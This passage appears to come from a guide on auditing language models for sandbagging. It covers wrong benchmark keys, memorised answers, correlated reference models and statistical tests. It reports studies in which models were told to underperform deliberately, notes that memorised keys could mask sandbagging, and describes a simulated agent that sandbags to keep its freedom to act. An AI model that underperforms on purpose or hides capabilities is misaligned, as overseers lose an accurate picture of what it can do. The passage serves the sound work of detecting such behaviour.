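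The researchers first estimated each model's ability from 16,300 items where models tended to agree with the key if they did well elsewhere in the same part of the benchmark. This kept most wrong keys from distorting the estimates. They then held the abilities fixed and fitted each item twice, once with a ceiling of 1, so that the curve rises as models get stronger, and once with a ceiling of 0, so that it falls from the floor towards zero.

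They compared how well the curves fit using log-likelihood, which here is the average logarithm of the probability a curve assigns to each model's actual answer. Values closer to zero are better. Suppose the weaker half of the models agree with a key 50% of the time and the stronger half never do. A rising curve fits best by staying nearly flat at 25%, which gives an average of −0.56. A falling curve can match both halves, which gives −0.35. The falling curve's value is higher by 0.21, and any positive difference flags the item as suspicious.

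Direct estimates of the ceiling are of limited use for finding wrong keys, because 12,357 of them were above 0.999 and another 151 were below 0.001, so they hardly rank the items within each group. They can also be misleading. One item with a wrong key got a ceiling of 0.73, although stronger models clearly agreed with the key less often. The comparison of the two curves caught that item.

The method flagged 874 items. To measure its accuracy, the researchers had GPT-5.4 read strong models' arguments for and against each key and classify the key as wrong, right or a matter of taste. Excluding matters of taste, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had wrong keys. Of all 874 flagged items, 81% had a key that was wrong or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of unflagged items.

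These figures depend on GPT-5.4's verdicts. Land and Bikel read every item outside GPQA Diamond with a difference above 0.05, and found that GPT-5.4 correctly identified many errors but sometimes upheld the key when both answers were acceptable. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models. Removing it hardly changed the ranking, but GPT-5.4 may make some of the same mistakes as the remaining models.

An auditor probably won't have 114 reference models, but the method still works with fewer. Of the 100 most suspicious items, 98% had wrong keys when all the models were used, 90% with 29 models and 85% with 15. With seven models the figure fell to 71%, slightly below the 75% from counting how many models' answers differed from each key. When items were ranked by how many of the ten strongest of the 114 models differed from the key, 91.5% of the top 200 had wrong keys, so an auditor without the time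 to fit curves can start with that count.

### When strong models are wrong together

Strong models sometimes give answers that differ from a correct key because they make the same mistake. The six flagged items in GPQA Diamond are probably examples. Experts wrote these questions, and two other experts had to answer each one correctly before it entered the set, so Land and Bikel treat the keys as right. On the flagged items, weak models answered almost at random, while stronger ones mostly chose the same plausible wrong option. Accuracy therefore falls as models get stronger, as it does when the key is wrong.

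One of the six questions is which of four molecules has a kind of symmetry called C3h. The answer key lists a large molecule, but most of the models that disagreed chose triisopropyl borate, which is much simpler. A model with a little knowledge of chemistry can make a persuasive case for the simpler molecule, while one with none has to guess and will sometimes match the key.

Twenty models that reject a key also provide less evidence than 20 independent experts would, because the models may have read the same mistaken web page or learned the same rule of thumb. If each model had an independent 20% chance of making a certain mistake, all 20 would almost never make it, but they would all make it if they had learned it from the same source. Land and Bikel therefore describe their flagged items as a list for people to review, not a list of corrections.

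Experts can also approve a wrong key, so some of the six GPQA keys may be wrong after all. Settling whether a key is right takes evidence about the question itself, such as a calculation or the item's source. In one arithmetic item flagged by the method, two neighbours each eat four apples a day, and the question is how many they eat in 30 days. Multiplying gives 240, but the key is 150 and 240 isn't among the options.

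### Errors copied from one benchmark to the next

The apple problem comes from GSM8K, whose original answer wrongly counts only one apple a day for one of the neighbours. A multiple-choice version of GSM8K copied that answer as its key. Errors spread this way because adapting an older benchmark takes much less work than writing new questions.

Converting a question can also introduce an error. A textbook problem about a hawk that drops its prey asks for the length of the prey's curved path, which is 209.1 metres. MMLU-Pro used a language model to help expand its questions to as many as ten options, and somewhere in this process the key became 198.7 metres, although 209.1 is among the options. JudgeBench, which tests whether models can tell right responses from wrong ones, later reused the question. It includes one response of 198.7 metres and another of 202.7. Both are wrong, but the key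 marks the first as correct.

A virology question was reused in a similar way, with a different result. In the original MMLU, the question is how viruses most commonly kill cells, and the keyed answer is that they induce apoptosis, a kind of programmed cell death. MMLU-Pro added more options, one of which described lysis, where the cell explodes as the virus multiplies. Land and Bikel note that lysis is equally well cited as the most common way. JudgeBench then marked a response that chose apoptosis as right and one that chose lysis as wrong.

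The original key for the virology item was correct, but the added option gave the item a second acceptable answer. An auditor therefore can't assume that an item is sound in MMLU-Pro just because reviewers approved it in MMLU. It is also risky to assume that MMLU-Pro corrected an item that was flawed in MMLU, since Gema and colleagues report that errors from MMLU survive in MMLU-Pro.

Newer benchmarks are not reliably cleaner. The method flagged about 10% of the fitted items in RewardBench 2, a 2025 benchmark that tests whether models can pick the best of four responses, but below 1% of those in the multiple-choice version of GSM8K. Rates also vary within RewardBench 2, where the method flagged 21% of items in the part that checks whether responses follow precise instructions and 7% in the part about safety. Some flagged items will be sound, but differences this large could easily produce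 shortfalls on individual topics.

Because some benchmarks copy items from others, the same few items could be responsible for a model's unexpectedly low virology scores on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and JudgeBench. An auditor should trace the items to their sources before treating the scores as independent confirmation.

### Wrong keys that a model has memorised

Benchmark questions and their keys circulate on the internet, so they may be in a model's training data. If the model memorises a wrong key, it gives the wrong answer and earns the point. Memorisation raises r in the formula, and once r is higher than a, the faulty items increase the score instead of lowering it.

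Memorising faulty keys could raise a model's virology score substantially. Llama 3.1 405B agreed with roughly 30% of the faulty keys. If it had memorised enough of them to raise this to 90%, its score on the full set would have been about 91% instead of 57%. Such a high score would be a reason to suspect memorisation, because a model that relies on knowledge can hardly get far above 60% on the original virology items.

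Gema and colleagues found that in professional law and formal logic, some models agreed with the key at least as often on faulty items as on sound ones. They suggest the models may have memorised the key, arguing that a model shouldn't otherwise be able to give the keyed answer to a faulty item. This is weak evidence, because most of the faulty items in these subjects have several correct answers. In one logic item, the key accepts one formula and rejects an equivalent one. A model that understands logic could choose either, so it may well match the key without having seen it. There were also only 18 faulty items in law and 13 in logic.

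A clearer case comes from a *reward model*, a model that scores other models' responses, usually to guide their training. Land and Bikel found that, on the benchmarks that ask for the best response, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the keys their method flagged, while the other reward models agreed with 38%. Being good at the task can't explain its higher agreement, since the flagged keys are the ones that stronger models tend to reject.

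The model was trained on 40 million pairs of responses drawn from public collections, which may overlap with the benchmarks. Its developer might also have tuned it to do well on the benchmarks without training on their items. Land and Bikel can't tell these explanations apart because the training data isn't public. The model may also have learned the same biases as the people or software that wrote the keys, such as a preference for longer responses. It showed no unusual agreement with flagged keys on the mathematics and science tests.

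Memorised answer keys can hide deliberate underperformance from an audit or make an honest model look as if it is underperforming. A model that gains 15 points on virology by memorisation could deliberately lose 15 and still match its predicted score. But memorisation on other topics raises the predicted score, so an honest model falls short on a topic it hasn't memorised. This could happen if a developer filtered documents about pathogens out of the training data and the filter also removed web pages containing virology test questions.

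A model can also agree with wrong keys because it avoids answers it knows are right. If it picks at random from the other three options on a four-option item, it will match a wrong key a third of the time, far more often than an honest model with the same knowledge. The auditor can distinguish this from memorisation by checking the sound items, where a model that memorised the keys should do very well and one that avoids right answers should do badly.

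### Correcting a topic's score

Before anyone reads an item, the auditor can use the limit to calculate how many items would need wrong keys to explain the whole shortfall. If that number is plausible, the auditor ranks the items by how many strong reference models give an answer that differs from the key, then sends the list to specialists. The ranking has to exclude the audited model's own answers, as estimates of difficulty do.

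Suppose the curve predicts 65% for a virology topic with 100 items, and the model scores 48%. Specialists find that 20 of the items have wrong answer keys. The model got 44 of the other 80 items right, and its answers matched four of the wrong keys. It therefore scored 55% on the items with correct keys, so the faulty items lowered its overall score by seven points.

The prediction needs the same correction, as it does with rescoring. If 5% of the items on other topics have wrong keys and the model's answers match a fifth of those keys, an observed 65% corresponds to about 67% on items with correct keys. The shortfall is then 12 points instead of the original 17.

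The specialists have to review the items marked correct as well as those marked incorrect. If they review only those marked incorrect, they will remove the 16 faulty items on which the model lost a point but keep the four on which it gained one. The score would rise to 48/84, or 57%, which is two percentage points too high. It also helps if they don't know which answer the audited model gave, because a well-written but mistaken answer could persuade them that the key is wrong.

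When an item has a clear correct answer and only the key is wrong, the auditor can correct the key and regrade the existing outputs instead of deleting the item. This keeps more items in the test. It also gives the auditor new evidence, since a developer may have trained the model on the old key but probably not on the corrected one. If the model answered most of the corrected items correctly, its low score on them came from the wrong keys, not from an attempt to conceal what it knew.

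## Checking a shortfall against all the causes

A topic can have wrong answer keys, unreadable outputs and multi-step questions at once, so an auditor may have to correct the same score several times. The order of the checks matters, because some give wrong results until the auditor has finished others.

### The order of the checks

The auditor corrects the answer keys first, because every later check depends on them. If an item's key is wrong, people who rescore outputs against it will reject correct answers, and strong reference models will be marked wrong, which makes the item look hard. Reviewing the keys first also keeps the audited model's outputs from swaying the specialists who review them. The auditor can run the reference models early to find keys that need review, but their scores mean little until the keys are right.

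The auditor next rescores the saved outputs, which takes reading time but no new test runs, except for outputs that hit a token limit. The auditor should rescore the reference models' outputs by the same rules. Otherwise, a model that happens to write in a format the software can parse will look more knowledgeable than one that doesn't.

The auditor can then compare the audited model with the reference models, and afterwards adjust for anything that makes the topic harder for the audited model than for the others. Adjusting for difficulty or multi-step questions before the comparison would count most of their effect twice, because the reference models' scores already reflect it.

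Changing the language or wording comes last because it takes the most work and produces new items. Someone has to write and check each new version, and every model has to answer again. A difficulty estimate for the old wording may not hold for the new one.

### A worked case

The numbers in this example are invented. A virology topic has 200 items with four options each. The frequency curve predicts a score of 0.72, but the model gets 90 right and scores 0.45, a shortfall of 27 points.

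Specialists find wrong keys on 20 items and correct them. The model had matched two of the wrong keys, and the software finds the correct answer in ten of the model's 20 saved outputs for these items. The model now has 90 − 2 + 10 = 98 right answers and a score of 0.49. Graders then read the 102 outputs still marked wrong and find correct answers in 14. They find no mistakes among the 98 credited answers, so the score rises to 112/200, or 0.56.

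The auditor makes the same repairs on the other topics, which raises the prediction for virology to 0.74. The shortfall grows from 16 points to 18.

Twenty reference models answer the same items. The auditor uses their results and the audited model's ability on other topics to calculate an expected virology score of 0.69, which replaces the frequency-based 0.74.

Two-step questions make up 40% of virology items but 20% of items in other topics. On the other topics, the audited model scores 30 points lower on two-step questions than on single-step ones, while the reference models' results imply a drop of 20 points for a model of its ability. The extra 10-point drop, on an extra 20% of the items, lowers the expected virology score by two points.

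Finally, 40 virology items, a fifth of the total, depend on a name that the audited model's tokenizer splits into many pieces. In other topics, replacing such names with equally common single-token names raises the model's score on the affected items by five points, so the auditor adjusts the overall virology score by one point. The auditor also tests every topic in French, and the virology score drops by as much as the others, so it needs no adjustment for language.

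| After this step | Observed score | Expected score | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.45 | 0.72 | 27 |
| Repairing the virology keys | 0.49 | 0.72 | 23 |
| Rescoring the virology outputs | 0.56 | 0.72 | 16 |
| Making the same repairs on other topics | 0.56 | 0.74 | 18 |
| Comparing with reference models | 0.56 | 0.69 | 13 |
| Adjusting for two-step questions | 0.56 | 0.67 | 11 |
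| Adjusting for split names | 0.56 | 0.66 | 10 |

To measure how far models usually fall from their expected scores, the auditor treats each reference model in turn as the audited one. Suppose their virology scores have a standard deviation of 4 points around the expected values, which covers both luck and ordinary differences in what models know. The adjustments for two-step questions and names add about 1.5 points of uncertainty, for a total of √(4² + 1.5²), or 4.3 points. Because the spread is estimated from only 20 models, a 95% interval needs 2.09 standard deviations on each side instead of the usual 1.96. The interval for the remaining 10-point gap is therefore about 1 to 19 points.

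That interval is valid only if the auditor chose virology in advance. An honest model would fall this far short on a given topic about 1.5% of the time, so a search through 57 topics would turn up about one such shortfall by chance.

The way the auditor runs the test can also make luck matter more than the calculation assumes. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found no detectable link between a model's answers to different questions when the answers were drawn independently. A link appeared when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same solved examples. An unlucky set of examples could therefore lower the score on the whole topic, so the auditor should repeat the run with different examples.

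### Why the corrections don't add up

An auditor could instead measure each correction separately, starting from the original scores every time, and add the results. In this example, that would give a very different answer:

| Correction | Points explained when measured alone | Points explained in sequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repairing the virology keys | 4 | 4 |
| Rescoring the virology outputs | 5.5 | 7 |
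| Making the same repairs on other topics | −2 | −2 |
| Comparing with reference models | 10 | 5 |
| Adjusting for two-step questions | 6 | 2 |
| Adjusting for split names | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 24.5 | 17 |

Adding up the separate corrections counts some of the lost points twice. Their total is 24.5 of the 27 points, which would leave a gap small enough to blame on luck, but the real gap is larger. If the reference models answer the items before the specialists repair the keys, they lose points on the same 20 wrong keys as the audited model. Their results then imply an expected score of 0.62 instead of 0.69, and much of that difference is already covered by the correction for wrong keys.

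The effect of two-step questions also overlaps with the reference models' results. A 30-point loss on an extra 20% of items explains six points of the shortfall from the frequency curve. The reference models lose 20 points on those items, so their results already include four of the six points.

Repairing the answer keys and rescoring together recover more than the sum of what each recovers alone. Three of the 14 correct answers that the graders found were on items with wrong keys. A grader using the old keys would have rejected these three, and software using the new keys couldn't read them.

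The sequence doesn't show how much each cause contributed either. If the auditor had rescored first, rescoring and repairing keys would each have explained 5.5 points, instead of seven and four. The score after both steps would still have been 0.56. The auditor should therefore report the final gap rather than attribute a fixed number of points to each cause.

### Gaps that models share

If all the models do worse than predicted on a topic, the cause is probably in the test, such as hard questions or a faulty key. If only the audited model does, the cause is more likely its training data, its tokenizer or an intention to score low. In the worked case, the reference models share five of the 18 points that remained after the repairs, so the other 13 are specific to the audited model.

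Designers of exams for people make a similar comparison. An item shows *differential item functioning* if equally able people from two groups have different chances of answering it correctly. A maths problem about cricket, for example, may be harder for pupils who have never seen the game than for equally able pupils who play it. To find such items, designers need *anchor items*, which work the same way in both groups and let them measure everyone's ability on one scale.

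Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, used this method on translated benchmarks. They treated each language version of the same items as a group and used answers from about 100 models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. Their anchors were the quarter of the items whose difficulty rank varied least between languages. They then tested whether each remaining item was harder or easier than in English, after allowing for the overall difference between the languages.

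On average, the difficulty of 31.8% of the items in a multilingual version of MMLU and 48.3% of those in MGSM, the multilingual mathematics test, had shifted significantly. Across both benchmarks, the typical shift changed the chance of a correct answer by roughly 22 percentage points. An auditor who tests a model in Swahili therefore can't use item difficulties measured in English and has to give the reference models the Swahili items too.

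An auditor looking for sandbagging uses the other topics as anchors. One of the two groups being compared contains only the model under test, and a single wrong answer can't show whether an item is unusually hard for that model, so the auditor has to test all the items in the topic together. The anchors should be topics on which the model has no plausible reason to hold back. If it held back on those too, the auditor would underestimate its ability and expect too low a score in virology.

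Land and Bikel made this comparison for many topics at once by estimating a separate ability for each model on each of 32 subsets of their benchmarks. They kept the item parameters fixed and fitted each ability only to the model's answers on that subset, with a weak pull towards the model's overall ability. They then subtracted the model's average estimate over all the subsets from each estimate.

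The reward models in the study did better than their own average at choosing between responses and worse on tests of mathematics. These differences were typically 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations of ability across all 114 models. Specialised training is the likely reason, so an auditor shouldn't treat a difference of this size as suspicious by itself.

An auditor who uses the method should again leave the suspect topic out of the model's average, although with 32 subsets this changes the deviation by only about 3%.

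### How independent the reference models are

Reference models often make the same mistakes because they share training data, tokenizers or developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong in results from HELM, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Two Llama models, one built on the other, did so 97% of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same company. It was also higher between more accurate models, which an auditor would choose as references for a strong model.

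Using models from different developers may not solve this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 forecasting questions. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the error was the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), and the outcome is the same for every model. If half the events happened, two forecasters who wrote down unrelated numbers with a standard deviation of 0.25 would still have errors with a correlation of 0.8.

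When all the models have the same gap, an auditor may blame the test even though the cause is how the models were trained. If every developer removed documents about pathogens from its training data, all the models would do badly on virology even if the test items were sound. The auditor should therefore check the items for faults rather than assume that a shared gap proves they are faulty.

Models with shared gaps also provide less information than their number suggests. If the virology residuals of M reference models have an average correlation of ρ, their mean is about as informative as that of

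effective number = M/(1 + (M − 1)ρ)

independent models. With 20 models and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is three.

A gap that all the reference models share doesn't show up in the spread between them, so the spread understates the uncertainty. In the worked case, if the correlation is 0.3 and the audited model doesn't share what the reference models have in common, the interval of 1 to 19 points widens to about −2 to 22, which includes zero. An auditor can reduce the problem by choosing reference models from several developers and leaving out those whose answers are nearly identical, as Land and Bikel did.

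### Explaining away a real gap

An auditor who tries enough corrections can make almost any gap disappear. Suppose ten further corrections have no real effect, and the measured effect of each varies randomly with a standard deviation of two points. An auditor who keeps only the corrections that shrink the gap will reduce it by an average of 0.8 points per correction tried, or eight points in total. The 10-point gap in the worked case would shrink to two. An auditor who hoped to find sandbagging could keep only the corrections that widen the gap and increase it to 18.

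The auditor can avoid this by deciding on the checks before seeing the virology score. The plan should list the corrections, their order, the data that will determine their size and the rules for graders. The auditor then reports every result, including those that widen the gap, such as the two points added by repairing the other topics. Applying the whole procedure to a few harmless topics also helps. If it leaves gaps of 10 points in botany and geography as well, a gap of that size in virology is not unusual.

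An auditor who fixes a plan in advance may choose a bad criterion and then have to keep it. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether a model told to underperform chooses its answers by position. Cacioli planned to conclude that it does if more than half of the answers kept the same letter after the options were reordered. Only 37.3% did, so Cacioli had to report the main result as ambiguous, although other planned analyses strongly suggested a preference for certain positions. An auditor can still add an unplanned check, but should report its result separately.

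### Adjusting for the model's own behaviour

Some causes that look innocent are under the model's control. Suppose 40 of its 200 virology outputs contain no answer. An auditor could lower the expected score from 0.66 to 0.53 because outputs without an answer get no credit. If the model left the answers out on purpose, this adjustment would hide 13 points of sandbagging.

The auditor should lower the expected score only for causes that the audited model can't influence, such as the wording of the items or the reference models' answers. If neither rescoring nor a second attempt can recover an unreadable output, that output counts as a missing answer, like a refusal.

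Rescoring follows this rule because it raises the observed score and leaves the expected one alone. But it doesn't show why the software couldn't read the answers. If the model deliberately made the 14 answers recovered in the worked case unreadable, the deliberate part of the shortfall could be as large as 17 points. The adjustment for two-step questions is borderline because it comes from the model's own answers, although on other topics. The auditor could report the gap as 10 points with the adjustment and 12 without it.

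This rule will sometimes be unfair to an honest model. If the model has trouble with the answer format in virology, it will have an unexplained gap unless the auditor measures the format's effect on harmless topics and lowers the expected score by that much.

Exam designers face a related problem when they remove items that show differential item functioning (DIF), meaning that the items work differently for different groups. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) used language models to analyse 42,180 items from American school tests in English and mathematics. Many of the words associated with DIF came from minor subtopics that the tests were meant to cover, so removing the items that contained them would have removed part of the subject. Similarly, an auditor who deleted every virology item on which the audited model did worse than the reference models would delete the shortfall under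 investigation.

### Scores below chance

A gap can remain after all these checks because the auditor missed an innocent explanation. Certain patterns in the answers would be more direct evidence of sandbagging.

The best-known pattern is a score below chance. Someone who guesses on 100 four-option questions should get about 25 right, and has less than a 1% chance of getting 14 or fewer. A person who scores that low probably recognises many of the right answers and avoids them. Neuropsychologists look for such scores to detect patients who fake memory problems.

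Few people who fake a problem score below chance, so a test for below-chance scores misses most of them. It would also miss most sandbagging by a capable model. In the worked case, the expected score is 0.66, so the model would have to drop 41 percentage points just to reach the chance level of 0.25.

*Below-Chance Blindness* tested whether models score below chance when told to underperform deliberately, as if they were much weaker models. Three models with at most 8 billion parameters answered 500 ten-option items from MMLU-Pro in each of four subjects. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below the chance level of 10%. The lowest score was 15.6%, for Llama-3-8B in law.

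Two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, mostly ignored the instruction to underperform and gave the same answer as before on 61–89% of items. They could avoid right answers, though, since Qwen scored 2.4% in economics and Phi scored 3.0% when the prompt asked for the option least likely to be correct. Llama followed the instruction and gave wrong answers to 35–70% of the items it had previously answered correctly, but it didn't consistently avoid the right answer. Larger models might behave differently, and so might a model that underperforms for its own reasons rather than because a prompt asks it to.

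A score below chance can also be innocent if the answer keys are wrong. Suppose a benchmark includes 40 virology items from one textbook chapter, all with incorrectly copied keys. A model that knows 93% of the answers would match about one key, while guessing would match about ten. The probability of matching one or none by guessing is about 1 in 7,000, so the result would look like strong evidence that the model is avoiding right answers, when it is actually giving them.

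Similarly, in Land and Bikel's study, the reward models other than Skywork's agreed with an average of only 38% of the flagged keys. Guessing would have matched roughly 46%, because the flagged items were a mix of two-option and four-option questions. An auditor should therefore correct the keys before testing for scores below chance.

### Patterns in the answers

Cacioli rotated the options of the same 2,000 items and confirmed that Llama-3-8B underperformed mainly by choosing answers in certain positions. When the model answered honestly, it scored 38.0% and spread its answers almost evenly over the ten letters. When told to underperform, it chose E about half the time, before and after the rotation. With the rotated options, it got 72.1% of the items right when the correct answer was E, but only 4.3% when it was A.

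An auditor could compare the model's choice of letters in virology with its choices on other topics. A preference for certain letters that appears only in virology would be more suspicious than one that appears everywhere. However, the evidence that such a preference indicates sandbagging comes from one small model, and nobody has measured how often honest models would raise a false alarm. Ali found that a preference for certain letters was the strongest pattern across 24 models apart from overall skill, but it came mostly from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and the prompts may not have asked any of the models to underperform.

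A model can also make its mistakes on unexpected items, missing easy ones while getting hard ones right. Suppose a model of a certain ability has a 90% chance of answering one item correctly and a 10% chance of answering another. It then has an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) of getting only the easy item right and a 1% chance (0.1 × 0.1) of getting only the hard one right, although both results give the same score. *Person-fit* statistics use such differences to measure how improbable a whole set of answers is for a test-taker of the estimated ability.

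Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tried such a statistic on 196 harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either on every request or only on some. With the threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary models, the statistic flagged at least 90% of the runs in which the instruction applied to some requests, but only 35% of the runs in which it applied to all. Comparing a model with its own earlier results caught 84% of the runs in which the instruction applied to every request.

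These models were refusing more than usual, not hiding knowledge, so the detection rates may not apply to a virology exam. Wrong answer keys and misread outputs would also cause false alarms on such an exam, because both can make a model appear to fail easy items.

An auditor might instead test directly whether sandbagging or incompetence better explains the answers. Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues did this in a simulation in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025). They divided the probability of the observed scores under one explanation by their probability under the other. The simulated agent faced 50 tests of dangerous abilities and lost its freedom to act if its total score passed a limit. The calculation separated sandbagging from incompetence almost perfectly when the limit was lenient, but was almost useless in some cases when the limit was strict.

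The simulation worked because the researchers could specify exactly how each kind of agent behaves. They assumed that an incompetent agent always takes the action with the lowest expected score. For a real exam, item response theory gives the probability of each answer from an honest model, but no comparable theory describes how a language model would sandbag.

### Weak elicitation

A model can also score low because the test doesn't bring out what it can do, which researchers call *weak elicitation*. The prompt may be unclear, for instance, or the model may need to see a solved example. If a better prompt or extra training raises the score, the model may have been sandbagging, or the original test may have been poor.

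*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is hard to distinguish from innocent causes of a low score, even with full access to the model. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and a second team had to identify which ones did. Training on a single correct example restored the sandbagging models' full performance on the tasks where they held back. But it also raised one honest model's score on a science test by 10 points, and another's score on a set of reasoning tasks by 10 points. The second team took the gain on the science test as a sign of sandbagging and wrongly accused that model.

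The remaining gap in the worked case is also 10 points. If similar training raised the audited model's virology score from 0.56 to 0.66, the gap would close, but the two honest models gained at least as much. The auditor should therefore give the reference models the same training, and train the audited model on other topics too. A gain of 10 points in virology would be more suspicious if the usual gain were two points than if it were eight.
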